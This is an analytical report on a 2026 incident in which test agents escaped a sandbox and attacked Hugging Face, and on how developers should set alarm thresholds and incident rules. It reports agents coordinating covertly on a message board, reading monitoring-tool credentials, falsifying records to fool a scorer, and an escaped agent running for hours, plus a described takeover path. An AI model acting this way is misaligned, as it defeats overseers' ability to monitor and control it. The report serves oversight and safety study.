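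Like the engineers who wrote memos about the shuttle's seals, the employees who sent these emails identified the right problem in advance. The burden of proof also shifted in the way Barkett and colleagues describe, since the employees had to justify a delay while the executives did not have to show that the tests were safe. It would help to know how many other warnings the executives received and how many came to nothing. Mediafax's *OpenAI, avertizată ani la rând de propriii angajați*, relaying a Reuters report of November 2026, says that staff had raised security concerns with executives and the board for years. Many of these concerns were about people stealing or leaking information, not agents breaking out.

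There is no record of anyone at OpenAI giving the false assurance that the agents were safe because nothing bad had happened yet. The security researcher Johann Rehberger described this mistake in a 2025 essay, which Willison (2025) quotes at length in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*. Rehberger argued that companies let AI models take important actions without supervision because it worked last time. In his view, they confuse the absence of a successful attack with good security. He was mostly concerned with outsiders who plant malicious instructions in material that a model reads. Many companies probably reason this way, but his essay doesn't show that OpenAI's on-call staff did so on 27 June.

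Structural secrecy fits the record best. Different groups at OpenAI saw the message board in May and June, but the leaders who handled the July repairs didn't know about it. This could have happened without anyone hiding anything. A research team might have seen the board as a curiosity, and a security team might have seen it as a network problem, when it was a sign that the models were cooperating against their instructions. OpenAI has since said that such behaviour doesn't fit neatly into its usual categories of incident, and it is writing new rules about who must be told.

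The fourth mechanism is harder to judge because outside oversight of AI companies was never strong enough to erode much. METR's investigators came only because OpenAI invited them, and OpenAI decided what they could examine. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* points out a gap in European law. Developers of the most capable models must report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office only once a model is on the market, and the research model behind most of the attack was never put on the market. But outside scrutiny has grown quickly since July, the opposite of what this mechanism would produce.

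OpenAI's behaviour also only partly fits the term "normalization of deviance". In Vaughan's account, NASA gradually accepted departures from a clear standard. OpenAI had a comparable standard for some of its agents, which it had meant to keep off the internet. But it allowed others limited web access, so a team that saw an agent online couldn't tell at a glance that something was wrong. It apparently had no settled rule about what to do when agents started writing to each other, and so no standard for staff to drift away from. Barkett and colleagues partly anticipate this objection by arguing that in a new technology, whatever companies usually do becomes the standard.

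They also suggest a way to tell normalization of deviance from ordinary learning. A company that is learning would be expected to change its safety rules when it discovers something new about safety, and one that is normalizing deviance to loosen them when a competitor gets ahead. OpenAI's new restrictions after July followed a discovery about safety, which suggests learning. But a few months of strict rules after a scandal is a short record. NASA also tightened its rules after Challenger and lost Columbia 17 years later.

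### How serious a warning it was

In a post written in a personal capacity, Ajeya Cotra, one of METR's investigators, gave one of the most alarming interpretations of the incident. Six months earlier, a typical case of reward hacking was a single agent altering a test so it would pass. Cotra thinks the Hugging Face attack was more than halfway from that to a full takeover. She expects that by about the end of February 2027, the most capable agents will probably be able to keep unauthorised copies of themselves running inside an AI company (a "rogue deployment"). Such agents might then recruit newer models, disable the company's monitoring and gradually take control of its research.

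Cotra calls the attack a major warning shot and fears it might be the last. The agents left plenty of evidence because they were trying to fool an automated scorer. She thinks they could easily have been more careful if they had been trying to fool people.

Her estimate of how close the incident came to a takeover is a judgement rather than a measurement, and nobody knows how much further the agents would have had to go or how hard that would have been. Some of the evidence supports her. On 19 July, agents in OpenAI's own systems read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool that had raised the alarm that day. An agent that controlled that tool could prevent the next warning. But during the period METR studied, the agents never achieved their main goal of fooling the scorer. Hugging Face detected the intrusion and cut them off without OpenAI's help, and OpenAI was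 able to shut down the models once it knew what they had done.

Others think that talk of rogue AI hides an ordinary failure of management. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed on 16 November 2026, says the attack was entirely foreseeable because OpenAI tested models it knew were dangerous in an environment it hadn't secured. Marcus likewise says that "so-called rogue agents" do what their developers programmed them to do, and he blames the company's greed. OpenAI disputes the state's account, and no court has ruled on it yet. A company spokesperson told NPR that the suit singles OpenAI out for a problem that every major AI developer has found.

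OpenAI itself calls the attack a warning shot, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). A warning shot can involve both bad management and dangerous models. If a company's carelessness lets hundreds of agents attack another company, the same carelessness could let more capable agents do something worse. The explanation matters more for the remedy. A better sandbox should be enough if the sandbox was the whole problem, but if the models are inclined to break out whenever they get stuck, it will work only until a model finds a flaw in it.

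In November, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the incident a complete mistake but defended the company's general approach. Infobae's *Ojalá lo de Hugging Face no hubiese pasado* (2026) reports that he regards iterative deployment (releasing successive models and learning from their use) as the only known way to make AI safe. He argued that some risks appear only when a system is used in the real world. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, added that the most frightening alternative would be to develop a system in isolation and then switch it on.

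Their argument has force, since people can't learn about every danger in a laboratory, but releasing models gradually to customers does nothing to protect against a model that becomes dangerous before its release. OpenAI never released the model that led the attack on Hugging Face, and had never intended to. The company was running an internal test with some safeguards off, and expected its sandbox to contain any failure. To prevent such attacks, a developer has to learn from what its own staff see during training and testing. In May and June, OpenAI's staff had already seen agents doing much of what they would later do at Hugging Face.

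## Setting the threshold for acting on an alarm

On 27 June 2026, OpenAI's on-call staff had to judge whether an alert justified stopping a hacking test, and they let the test continue. Developers cannot treat every alert as the start of a disaster, so they have to set an alarm threshold, the probability of a real fault above which their staff will act.

### Misses and false alarms

Signal detection theory describes how well a detector can tell real signals from background noise. Suppose a monitoring program reads the record of each agent's run and gives the run a suspicion score. Harmless runs score 40 on average and dangerous ones 70, and both sets of scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10. Some harmless runs score higher than some dangerous ones, so no cut-off separates them perfectly. The table shows what would happen in 100,000 runs if 100 were dangerous.

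| Score that sets off the alarm | Dangerous runs caught | Dangerous runs missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 50 | 50 | 135 |
| 60 | 84 | 16 | About 2,270 |
| 50 | 98 | 2 | About 15,850 |

Lowering the cut-off from 70 to 60 adds about 63 false alarms for each extra dangerous run caught. Lowering it again to 50 adds about 1,000 for each.

A better monitor can reduce misses without adding false alarms. If dangerous runs scored 80 on average, a cut-off of 60 would catch 98 of the 100. Until someone builds that monitor, the developer has to choose a cut-off. A sentry makes the same kind of choice when she reacts to fainter noises in wartime than in peacetime, although her hearing hasn't changed.

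### When acting is worth the cost

Let p be the probability that a fault is real, C the cost of acting needlessly, and L the loss that acting would avert if the fault is real, after subtracting the cost of the action. Acting saves pL on average and wastes (1 − p)C. It is worthwhile when

pL > (1 − p)C, or equivalently p > C/(C + L).

If stopping a test needlessly would waste $10,000, and stopping it in time would avert a loss of $990,000, the threshold is 10,000/1,000,000, or 1 per cent.

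An engineer who ignores an alarm because it is probably a fluke is in effect using a threshold of 50 per cent. That threshold is correct only if C and L are equal. When L is much larger than C, ignoring an alarm can be a mistake even if the alarm is probably false.

Suppose one case in 1,000 has a fault, and a detector catches 90 per cent of faults but also goes off in 5 per cent of the cases without one. In 100,000 cases there are 100 faults, which set off 90 alarms. The other 99,900 cases set off 4,995. Only 90 of the 5,085 alarms, or about 1.8 per cent, are real. Acting on every alarm is still worthwhile if ignoring a real fault does more than 4,995/90, or about 56, times as much harm as acting on a false alarm.

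The result depends heavily on how common faults are, which a developer may not know. If only one case in 10,000 had a fault, about 0.18 per cent of the alarms would be real, and L would have to be about 556 times C.

### Alarm fatigue

The formula treats each alarm separately, but people who have answered many false alarms may respond slowly to a real one, or not at all. Hospital staff call this alarm fatigue.

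Drew, Harris and colleagues (2014), in *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*, recorded all 2,558,760 alarms from the bedside monitors of 461 adults in intensive care over 31 days. Most were silent messages on a screen, but 381,560 made a sound, or 187 per bed per day, about one every eight minutes. Specialist nurses checked 12,671 alarms that signalled an abnormal heart rhythm and judged 88.8 per cent of them false; a patient brushing his teeth, for example, could set off an alarm for a deadly rhythm.

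Even a correct alarm may call for no action. Of 168 correct alarms for ventricular tachycardia, a dangerously fast heartbeat, 93 per cent were for episodes too short to need treatment. This is partly why published figures differ so much. *Coping strategies of intensive care units nurses in alarm management* cites a study in which 70.8 per cent of alarms were valid and 15.3 per cent false, but a valid alarm may be set off by a drop in oxygen that corrects itself within seconds.

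*Video analysis of factors associated with response time to physiologic monitor alarms* (Bonafide, Localio and Holmes, 2017) found that in a children's hospital, fewer than 1 per cent of alarms required action and nurses took more than ten minutes on average to respond. The nurses may have been busy, so this delay doesn't prove that false alarms slow people down. Psychology experiments, summarised in *Association between exposure to nonactionable physiologic monitor alarms and response time*, provide better evidence. When most alarms were false, people quickly learned to ignore them or answer more slowly.

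Nurses describe the same habit. In *Mechanism, contributing factors, and coping strategies of alarm fatigue*, one nurse said that if a patient's alarm had been sounding for days, they would silence it without checking. In 2010 a patient at a prestigious American hospital died after several alarms for a low heart rate. Drew and colleagues report that nobody on the unit recalled hearing the alarms, and that federal investigators concluded alarm fatigue had contributed to the death.

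A more sensitive detector can therefore make people less safe. In the earlier example, a cut-off of 60 catches 84 dangerous runs and a cut-off of 50 catches 98. If staff respond to 95 per cent of alarms at the first setting, they deal with 80 dangerous runs. If the extra false alarms at the second setting reduce their response rate to 70 per cent, they deal with only 69. The loss from a needless response, C, should include this effect on later responses.

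Helping staff decide which alarms to check first may work better than changing the threshold. *Faster clinical response to the onset of adverse events* reports an experiment in which nurses wore a smartwatch that gave them this help. Their median response time to alarms needing action fell from 8.12 to 3.27 minutes.

Sorting matters even more in an emergency, when one fault can set off many alarms at once. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island found that more than 100 alarms went off in the first few minutes, and the operators couldn't suppress the unimportant ones. A valve had stuck open and was draining the reactor's cooling water, but the operators thought it had closed because of a light on the panel. The instruments showed pressure and temperature, but no display indicated directly that the combination meant the water was turning to steam.

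Thirteen months before the accident, the nuclear industry had also received a much less conspicuous warning, in a memo by an engineer at the reactor system's supplier. He described an earlier incident in which operators had mistakenly turned off the emergency cooling. He warned that the same mistake could cause a very serious accident under other conditions and urged the company to send operators clear instructions, but it sent none. The commission called this a lack of "closure", meaning that people in the industry raised and studied safety problems without resolving them. A lower alarm threshold would not have fixed this, since the engineer had already noticed the danger and proposed a remedy.

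### When the response is the catastrophe

Acting on a false alarm may waste only a few minutes of a nurse's time, but it can start a nuclear war if an officer launches missiles in response to a false report of a nuclear attack.

On 9 November 1979, computers at the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), which watches for attacks on the United States and Canada, falsely reported a massive Soviet missile attack. American missile crews went on their highest alert, bomber crews boarded their planes, and the president's airborne command post took off without him. After six minutes, satellites had not confirmed any missiles, and leaders decided against retaliation. The Union of Concerned Scientists blames a technician who loaded a training tape into a live computer. The National Security Archive, which published declassified records of the incident, instead attributes the false alarm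 to routine testing of an overworked computer system. UPI (2019) reports that NORAD's commander later said the exact failure couldn't be replicated.

Three more false alarms followed in 1980. NORAD's computer constantly sent other command centres a count of incoming missiles, partly to check that the line was working. The count was normally a string of zeros, but a faulty chip worth less than 50 cents began to put 2s among them. On 28 May two centres briefly saw reports of thousands of missiles. Nobody raised the alert, but NORAD began a technical investigation. On 3 June a screen at Strategic Air Command, which controlled the bombers, showed two missiles and then 200. Within about two minutes, the command had ordered crews to board their aircraft and start the engines.

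In the US Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), Secretary of Defense Harold Brown explained to President Carter that crews started their engines, even when officers knew the data were ambiguous, because bombers on the ground might not survive a real attack. The officers had suspected a false alarm from the beginning, since the satellites and radars had detected nothing, and no bomber taxied or took off.

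Strategic Air Command could use a low threshold for starting engines because crews could shut them down again. Other responses also came in stages (Russian Nuclear Forces Project, 2023). Command centres held 1,500 to 2,000 routine conferences a year about possible missile launches, and judged fewer than 100 of the launches a potential threat to North America. Senior commanders joined at the second level of conference, and the president joined only at the third level.

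The stages didn't work perfectly. On 3 June an officer called a second-level conference even though every command post reportedly believed the data were wrong, and this led Pacific Command to launch its airborne command post. NORAD then installed a software fix, but it failed to catch the same fault three days later, and the crews started their engines again. Brown told Carter he was determined not to let repeated false alarms lead people to ignore a real one.

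Time reports that Brown also assured Carter there was "no chance" of "irretrievable actions" based on ambiguous computer information. But in 1985 GAO, the auditing agency of the US Congress, said the false warnings had brought American forces "uncomfortably close to premature reactions".

A well-known false alarm happened in the Soviet Union on 26 September 1983. A computer reported that a satellite had detected one missile launch from the United States, and a few minutes later it reported several more. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, and his crew checked the system and found no malfunction, but they could see no missiles in the satellite's images, and Petrov reported a false alarm.

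Podvig (2025), in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, gives Petrov's reasons for judging the alarm false: a surprise attack was unlikely even in that tense year, the United States would not attack with only a few missiles, and the satellite system was new and unreliable. Suppose there was a 1 in 100,000 chance of an American attack that night, a 1 in 100 chance that an attack would begin with so few missiles, and a 1 in 1,000 chance of a false alarm like this one. A false alarm would then be 10,000 times as likely as an attack with so few missiles.

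According to Podvig, the system had apparently sent the alarm to Moscow automatically before Petrov gave his assessment. This contradicts the popular version, repeated by the Arms Control Association, in which Petrov saved the world by refusing to pass the alarm on. Even if his superiors had believed the alarm, they would at most have issued a "preliminary command", which would have made it possible to transmit a launch order. The Soviet plan was to wait for nuclear explosions on Soviet territory before giving that order, so Podvig thinks a catastrophe was extremely unlikely. Chatham House gives Petrov more credit because his report calmed a situation that could have led to the preliminary command, so he may well have made the night safer.

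For a missile launch, C is the harm from starting a nuclear war by mistake. L is much smaller than the damage from a real attack, because launching can't stop missiles already on their way. The Soviet Union reduced L further by building forces that could survive an attack and retaliate. If C is 99 times L, the threshold is 99 per cent, far above the confidence that a new and unreliable satellite system could justify.

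Petrov's scepticism differed from the habit of dismissing anomalies as flukes. He decided that the alarm didn't show an attack, but the military still appointed a commission to find the cause. The commission reportedly found that the software had misread the satellite's signal in difficult lighting. Peace Magazine's *Colonel Petrov's Good Judgment* suggests that clouds could reflect sunlight towards the satellite around the autumn equinox. The fault was therefore probably systematic, and could have returned when the sun and satellite lined up again.

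Podvig also thinks that frequent malfunctions made Soviet officers less likely to act rashly, because they didn't trust the warning system. Their distrust was useful because launching missiles by mistake was worse than failing to act, but distrust of alarms can be deadly in a hospital, where doing nothing is usually the worse mistake.

### Pausing a training run

A developer that pauses a training run needlessly loses time and money, but it can restart the run from the last saved copy of the model. The pause doesn't cause the disaster it was meant to prevent. The table below is based on the assumptions that a real fault would cause a $10 billion loss and that each response would avert all of it.

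| Response | Cost if the alarm is false | Alarm threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Two engineers investigate for a day | $5,000 | About 1 in 2 million |
| The developer pauses the run for two days | $5 million | About 1 in 2,000 |
| The developer abandons the model | $1 billion | 1 in 11 |

If the detector from the earlier example went off, the probability of a real fault would be about 1.8 per cent. That justifies an investigation and a pause but not abandoning the model. The same evidence may be strong enough for one response and much too weak for another, which people can overlook when they argue about whether an alarm is "serious".

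An investigation can't prevent damage that happens before it ends. The agents that attacked Hugging Face spread within hours, so engineers who spent a day reading logs while similar agents kept running could finish too late. Pausing the agents gives engineers time to learn more before anyone makes an expensive decision.

Further checks help only if they don't share a weakness with the first check or with each other. Suppose the engineers run a second check that is independent of the first and equally accurate. If it also finds a fault, the probability of a fault rises from 1.8 to about 24 per cent, enough to justify abandoning the model. If it finds nothing, the probability falls to about 1 in 530, which is still above the threshold for a pause. If a third check also finds nothing, the probability falls to about 1 in 5,000, low enough for the developer to restart the run.

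Frequent pauses can seriously disrupt training. A developer that used this detector on 1,000 runs a week would get about 51 alarms, only about one of them real. If it stopped all its training for two days each time, it would hardly train anything. It could instead pause only the affected run, or have staff investigate each alert for ten minutes before pausing if the agent couldn't do serious harm in that time. A long pause could also let a less careful competitor take the lead, so C should include that risk.

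### Which alarms come first

Staff rarely have reliable values for p, C and L when an alert arrives. The formula and the cases above suggest five criteria they can apply without those values.

| Criterion | What to ask | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Severity if real | How bad is the worst plausible explanation? | A greater loss lowers the threshold |
| Reversibility | Could people undo the harm? Could they undo the response? | Permanent harm raises L, and a reversible response lowers C |
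| A safeguard crossed | Did the system get past something that should have stopped it? | Fewer barriers remain, and any safety argument that relied on this one is wrong |
| An unexplained mechanism | Can anyone say how it happened, and reproduce it? | A repair may miss the cause |
| Recurrence | Has it happened before, perhaps to another team? | A one-off cause becomes less likely |

Severity and reversibility determine how much evidence staff need before they act on an alert, and the other three criteria help them judge how much evidence they have. Staff should therefore not just count how many criteria an alert meets. A chatbot that misspells the same word every day may have a recurring fault that nobody can explain, but its developer needn't stop work to investigate.

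NORAD's false alarms show why a missing explanation matters. After 3 June, engineers knew roughly what the error looked like and wrote software to block it, but the same hardware produced the error again on 6 June. They eventually avoided the faulty part by switching to a backup computer with different hardware and software.

Repeated anomalies are easy to miss if nobody keeps records. According to the Russian Nuclear Forces Project, NORAD's equipment sent false information two or three times a year without any real signal from outside, but NORAD didn't record these errors before June 1980. An officer who saw one couldn't look up earlier cases. Records also have to reach the people who decide, which didn't happen with OpenAI's first message board.

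### An invented alert

Suppose that at two in the morning a monitoring tool reports that an agent in training has opened a file containing the password to the server that stores the company's model weights. The agent's task was to make a sorting program faster, and the sandbox should have made the file unreadable.

The engineer on call can apply the criteria within minutes. The agent might be able to copy the weights to an outside computer, and the company might never get every copy back. The agent has already bypassed a safeguard, and she can't explain how. She searches the previous month's logs and finds that two other agents opened the same file, so a one-off glitch is unlikely.

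She guesses there is a 2 per cent chance the agents would steal the weights, and that the theft would cost $1 billion. A six-hour pause would cost $600,000, so it is worthwhile if the chance of theft is above a threshold of about 0.06 per cent. She pauses the run, since the pause would be worthwhile even if her guess were 30 times too high. She also changes the password and saves the logs, which cost almost nothing. She doesn't recommend abandoning the run, because that would cost $200 million, which raises the threshold to about 17 per cent.

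By morning a colleague has discovered that someone changed the file's permissions by mistake. This explains how the agents could open the file, but the engineers still need to know why they did. If the agents opened every file in the folder while looking for test data, theft is much less likely, and the company can fix the permissions and resume the run. If one of them tried the password on the server, the probability of theft may well exceed 17 per cent.

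The same night, another alert reports that an agent keeps filling its disk with temporary files and crashing. This fault is also recurring and unexplained, but it can wait until Monday because it has crossed no safeguard and the company can easily undo the harm.

### Enormous losses and tiny probabilities

If the possible loss is large enough, the formula seems to justify acting on any alarm, however improbable the danger. Suppose someone values each of the world's eight billion lives at $10 million. Extinction would then be a loss of $80 quadrillion, so a $5 million pause would be worthwhile if it had more than a 1 in 16 billion chance of preventing extinction. Almost any strange output might seem to meet that standard.

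Philosophers call an extreme version of this problem Pascal's mugging. A stranger asks for your wallet and says that if you refuse, he will use magic powers to kill an unimaginable number of people. You don't believe him, but he can always name a number so large that the calculation favours paying.

Part of the reply is that L is the loss a response would avert, which can be much smaller than the worst imaginable disaster. If a model too weak to write a working program prints a threat to destroy humanity, pausing it would avert almost no loss.

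Tiny probabilities can also favour doing nothing. If someone counts a 1 in 16 billion chance that a pause prevents extinction, she must also count the chance that it causes extinction, perhaps by letting a careless competitor build a dangerous system first. Nobody can estimate these chances well enough to say which is larger. A NORAD officer who considered only the danger of ignoring a real attack could have justified launching missiles on almost any alarm.

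A company with limited staff can avoid part of the problem by ranking alarms instead of testing each one against a fixed threshold. If it can investigate ten alarms a week, it should choose the ten with the highest expected benefit relative to cost, pL/C. Alarms that point to the same catastrophe and cost the same to investigate have the same L and C, so the best-supported ones come first.

The company could instead ignore every risk below some fixed probability, but the ignored risks could add up to a large one. There is no generally accepted rule for combining tiny probabilities with enormous losses.

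Investigating the AI incidents of 2026 can be justified without such a rule. Mythos 5 misbehaved repeatedly in AISI's July test, so the case for investigating didn't rest on a one in a billion chance of misbehaviour. It is much harder to estimate the chance that a similar failure in a stronger model would be irretrievable. Engineers can spend a day reading the logs without anyone having to defend such an estimate, but someone who wants to stop AI development for years has to defend one, because the harm from being wrong would be very large.

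## Rules that fix the response before the alarm

The engineer in the invented example compared costs and probabilities at two in the morning. Most people who answer alarms have less time, and someone nearby usually wants the work to continue. An organisation can make much of the decision before anyone knows which alarm will come or whose deadline it will threaten.

### What a rule can settle

Suppose a chemical plant has a written rule that the operator on duty must shut a tank's inlet if the pressure passes 10 bar. Only the safety manager may reopen it, and only after someone has found the cause. When the gauge reads 11 bar, the operator shuts the inlet without having to persuade anyone that the tank might burst.

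The rule matters most if an hour's inspection leaves everyone unsure whether the gauge is faulty. It keeps the tank shut until somebody shows that it is safe, so those who want to carry on can't restart it just by saying "it was probably a fluke".

Mulloy had a point when he objected to a new launch rule on the eve of Challenger's flight, because a limit proposed that late can look like an excuse for delay even when it is right. If NASA had agreed on a lowest safe temperature for the seals months earlier, Thiokol's engineers would only have had to check the temperature against it.

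A rule also makes it easier to tell afterwards whether someone failed to act. OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face break-in says that some early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published the same day, says they "should have". The company apparently had no settled rule for whether such signals required a response.

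### How the US Navy treats small failures

In April 1963 the submarine USS *Thresher* sank during a test dive, killing all 129 people aboard. The US Navy responded with the SUBSAFE programme, which covers the parts that keep the sea out of a submarine and help it return to the surface. The navy certifies a submarine only with recorded evidence, such as a measurement or test result, that these parts are sound, so a weld with a missing record doesn't pass even if it looks good.

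Between 1915 and 1963 the navy lost 16 submarines outside combat. Since then it has lost one, USS *Scorpion* in 1968, which did not have full SUBSAFE certification. A fall from one loss every three years to one in more than sixty years is too large to be luck, but SUBSAFE doesn't explain all of it, because designs and training also improved over the same period. A similar program would be harder for an AI developer to run, because nobody can list the parts of a neural network that keep an agent in its sandbox the way engineers can list the parts of a submarine that keep the sea out.

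High-reliability organisations run dangerous systems for years with very few accidents. Karl Weick and Kathleen Sutcliffe, who study them, describe a seaman on an aircraft carrier who reported losing a tool on the deck, where a jet engine could have sucked it in. The ship sent its airborne planes to bases on land until the crew found the tool. The next day the seaman received a formal commendation for reporting his own mistake.

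It is hard to know how much such habits contribute, because researchers chose these organisations for their good records, and others with the same habits may have had accidents. For his book *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan searched the records of America's nuclear forces, which also looked very reliable from outside, and found a long series of near misses. In one, during the Cuban missile crisis, a guard in Minnesota shot at a figure climbing a fence, probably a bear, and set off a sabotage alarm. Someone had wired the alarm at an air base in Wisconsin wrongly, so it gave the signal for pilots to take off in fighters carrying nuclear weapons. An officer drove onto the runway to stop them.

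The pilots were following their commanders' predetermined response, which was itself the danger. Fixed responses are safest when they are easy to reverse, such as pausing a training run.

### Near misses and accidents in aviation

On 1 December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Dulles airport, near Washington, descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people aboard. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the ground. United warned its own pilots, but the warning didn't reach TWA's.

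In 1976 the FAA and NASA set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System to spread such warnings. Pilots, mechanics and air traffic controllers send accounts of near misses to NASA, which removes their names before sharing the lessons. Anyone who reports an accidental violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty, though this doesn't cover crimes or accidents. NASA collects the reports because pilots were reluctant to confess to the FAA, which can suspend their licences.

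A separate body, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), investigates accidents and can compel companies to hand over evidence. The airline and the manufacturer help because they know the aircraft, but the board decides on the probable cause. Courts may not use its reports in lawsuits for damages. The board can't order changes, but it sends recommendations to the FAA, which must answer within 90 days and may decline to adopt them.

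Separate systems make sense for near misses and accidents. A pilot can keep a near miss to herself, so she needs a reason to report it. A company can't hide a crash but may try to control the evidence, so investigators need legal power over that evidence. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) points out that collecting both kinds of event lets investigators review single cases and look for patterns across many.

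Flying has become much safer since 1976. Airlines also gained better engines, simulators and collision warnings in that time, so nobody can say how much of the improvement came from near-miss reports. The reports can't show how often a mistake happens, because people choose whether to send them.

Aviation also shows that a written rule may not change what people do. Most airlines tell pilots to abandon a landing if the aircraft isn't at the right speed and on the right path by a set height, often 1,000 feet. The rule leaves little to judgment, and pilots can fly around and try again. Yet a Flight Safety Foundation study found that pilots continued about 97 per cent of unstable approaches. Nearly all of these ended in safe landings, which probably taught pilots that the rule was too strict. The study also found that abandoning a landing carries some danger, so following the rule every time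 would not remove all the risk.

### What AI developers have promised

The plan OpenAI published in August 2026 puts the burden of proof on staff who would dismiss an alert. Monitors read models' chains of thought and notify staff of worrying activity, aiming to do so within 30 minutes. The most severe alerts, such as one for an agent that crosses a critical security boundary, page someone at any hour. OpenAI expects the responders to pause the activity unless they can conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

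Under this rule, tracing the 27 June scan to a hacking test would not have justified continuing the test, because the alert was real.

People still have to carry out the pause. In August OpenAI was building a system to end a test automatically if nobody answered the page, and it described fully automatic shutdown for severe problems as a long-term goal. It was also still listing the behaviours that staff must escalate. The list is meant to include unauthorised coordination between agents, which would have covered the first message board in May. The company promised to decide who may stop a run, isolate a system or approve a restart.

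The plan had an early test on 20 September. According to California's complaint, an escaped agent kept running that day for two hours after OpenAI detected it. Staff missed the plan's limit by about an hour and a half if the alert counted as severe and reached them promptly. If it didn't count as severe, the plan's definition of a severe alert was too narrow.

OpenAI says its current monitors would have paged staff more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. However, it tuned its monitoring techniques with hindsight from that incident, so this is weak evidence about how well they would detect the next one. In October, METR reported that two outside researchers spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's monitoring system and found several new weaknesses.

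The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* sets alert thresholds for capabilities. When tests suggest that a model is close to being able to help with a severe cyberattack, for example, the company assesses the risk and draws up a response plan. This procedure covers the response to a test score, not what an engineer should do when an agent leaves its sandbox.

Anthropic's compliance framework for California, published in December 2025, covers its response to safety incidents. More unusually, the company lets outsiders see those incidents. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, relaying a TechCrunch report, says the researchers have company laptops, office space and access to internal tools. They may publish their own assessments of Anthropic's incidents. The company can ask them to remove only certain kinds of information,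 such as customer data and model architecture details, and METR can say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified.

This gives METR more freedom than it had at OpenAI in August, but Anthropic still chose the arrangement. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that Anthropic named Accenture as its first embedded evaluator, although the two companies already run a joint business group. Other evaluators argued in an open letter that nobody with significant business ties to a developer should do this work.

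### What the law requires after an incident

Three laws give developers of the most capable models a duty to report. The European row combines the AI Act with its voluntary code of practice, which sets the deadlines and which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed.

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU AI Act and code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | Since January 2026 | From January 2027 | Duties since August 2025, enforcement since August 2026 |
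| Trigger | Death or injury from stolen weights or loss of control; harm from a catastrophic risk; or a model that deceives its developer in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk | Nearly the same list | Death; serious harm to health, property, the environment or fundamental rights; serious disruption of critical infrastructure; under the code, also a serious cybersecurity breach |
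| Deadline | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Recipient | California's Office of Emergency Services; for imminent danger, an appropriate authority such as the police | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| Does a near miss count? | Only if it involves deception of that kind | Only if it involves deception of that kind | Not by itself, but a report on a serious incident should include data on related near misses |
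| Does an internal test count? | Yes, unless the test was designed to provoke the deception | Broadly as in California | Only if the model is on the market |

SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as the risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The attack on Hugging Face fell far short of that threshold and injured nobody, so SB 53 would cover it only if it qualified as deception. The agents practised falsifying their own records, but they were trying to fool an automated scorer, and lawyers could argue about whether that counts as deceiving OpenAI. Whitford (2026), in *Autonomous hacks show gap in US frontier AI risk response*, identifies the gap facing lawmakers as serious incidents in testing and training that pose no imminent catastrophic risk.

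Suhas Subramanyam, a Democratic congressman from Virginia, told reporters he believed the attack was unprecedented but couldn't be sure, because reporting such incidents is still voluntary. He wants Congress to make reporting mandatory, according to The Indian Express' *After OpenAI's bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*. He co-sponsors the FRONTIER Act, one of the bills now before Congress.

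California's 15-day deadline runs from when the developer discovers the incident, and Europe's deadlines run from when the developer learns that its model was involved. If a developer explains an anomaly away, as OpenAI's staff did with the scan in June, the deadlines may never take effect.

A duty to report near misses would keep staff from dismissing anomalies as flukes if the trigger were something they can see without first agreeing on a cause, such as an agent reaching a network that its sandbox should have blocked. The drawback is that regulators would soon suffer alarm fatigue if they received a report of every blocked connection.

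### METR's proposal for outside investigations

METR published a proposal for investigating serious incidents on 28 July 2026, a day before its investigators arrived at OpenAI. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR wants developers to log all incidents in which agents act against their users' or developers' intentions, and outside researchers to lead, or at least thoroughly review, the investigation of the worst ones.

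METR wants investigators to establish how the agent's reasoning changed during the incident, whether it tried to deceive people, and whether it would have done something worse in other circumstances. They would then look for the cause in training and judge whether the developer's fixes address it. This is a much broader investigation than finding the security flaw in a sandbox. METR also asked for much more access than it received.

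| What METR asked for | What its investigators had at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| The ability to run every model involved | GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the internal model that did most of the hacking |
| Complete transcripts | About 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files, with a small share of the activity missing |
| Interviews with staff | Staff answered questions, but the company's own investigation was out of scope |
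| Searches of the training data for similar behaviour | Earlier incidents in training were out of scope |

METR could therefore describe in great detail what the agents did, but it could not trace their behaviour to a cause in training, which its proposal had mainly aimed to do. OpenAI did invite the investigators back twice and gave them more data. The investigators used roughly $400,000 of computing credits, which OpenAI supplied free. METR's chief scientist, Hjalmar Wijk, told reporters that the AI models analysing the transcripts were "very credulous" and often accepted the rogue agents' reasoning.

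METR concedes that a full investigation could take weeks or months, and suggests publishing narrower findings first. Similarly, the NTSB usually releases basic facts about a month after a crash and its conclusions a year or more later. A developer can't reasonably keep every model switched off for that long, so it would still need its own rule for when to restart.

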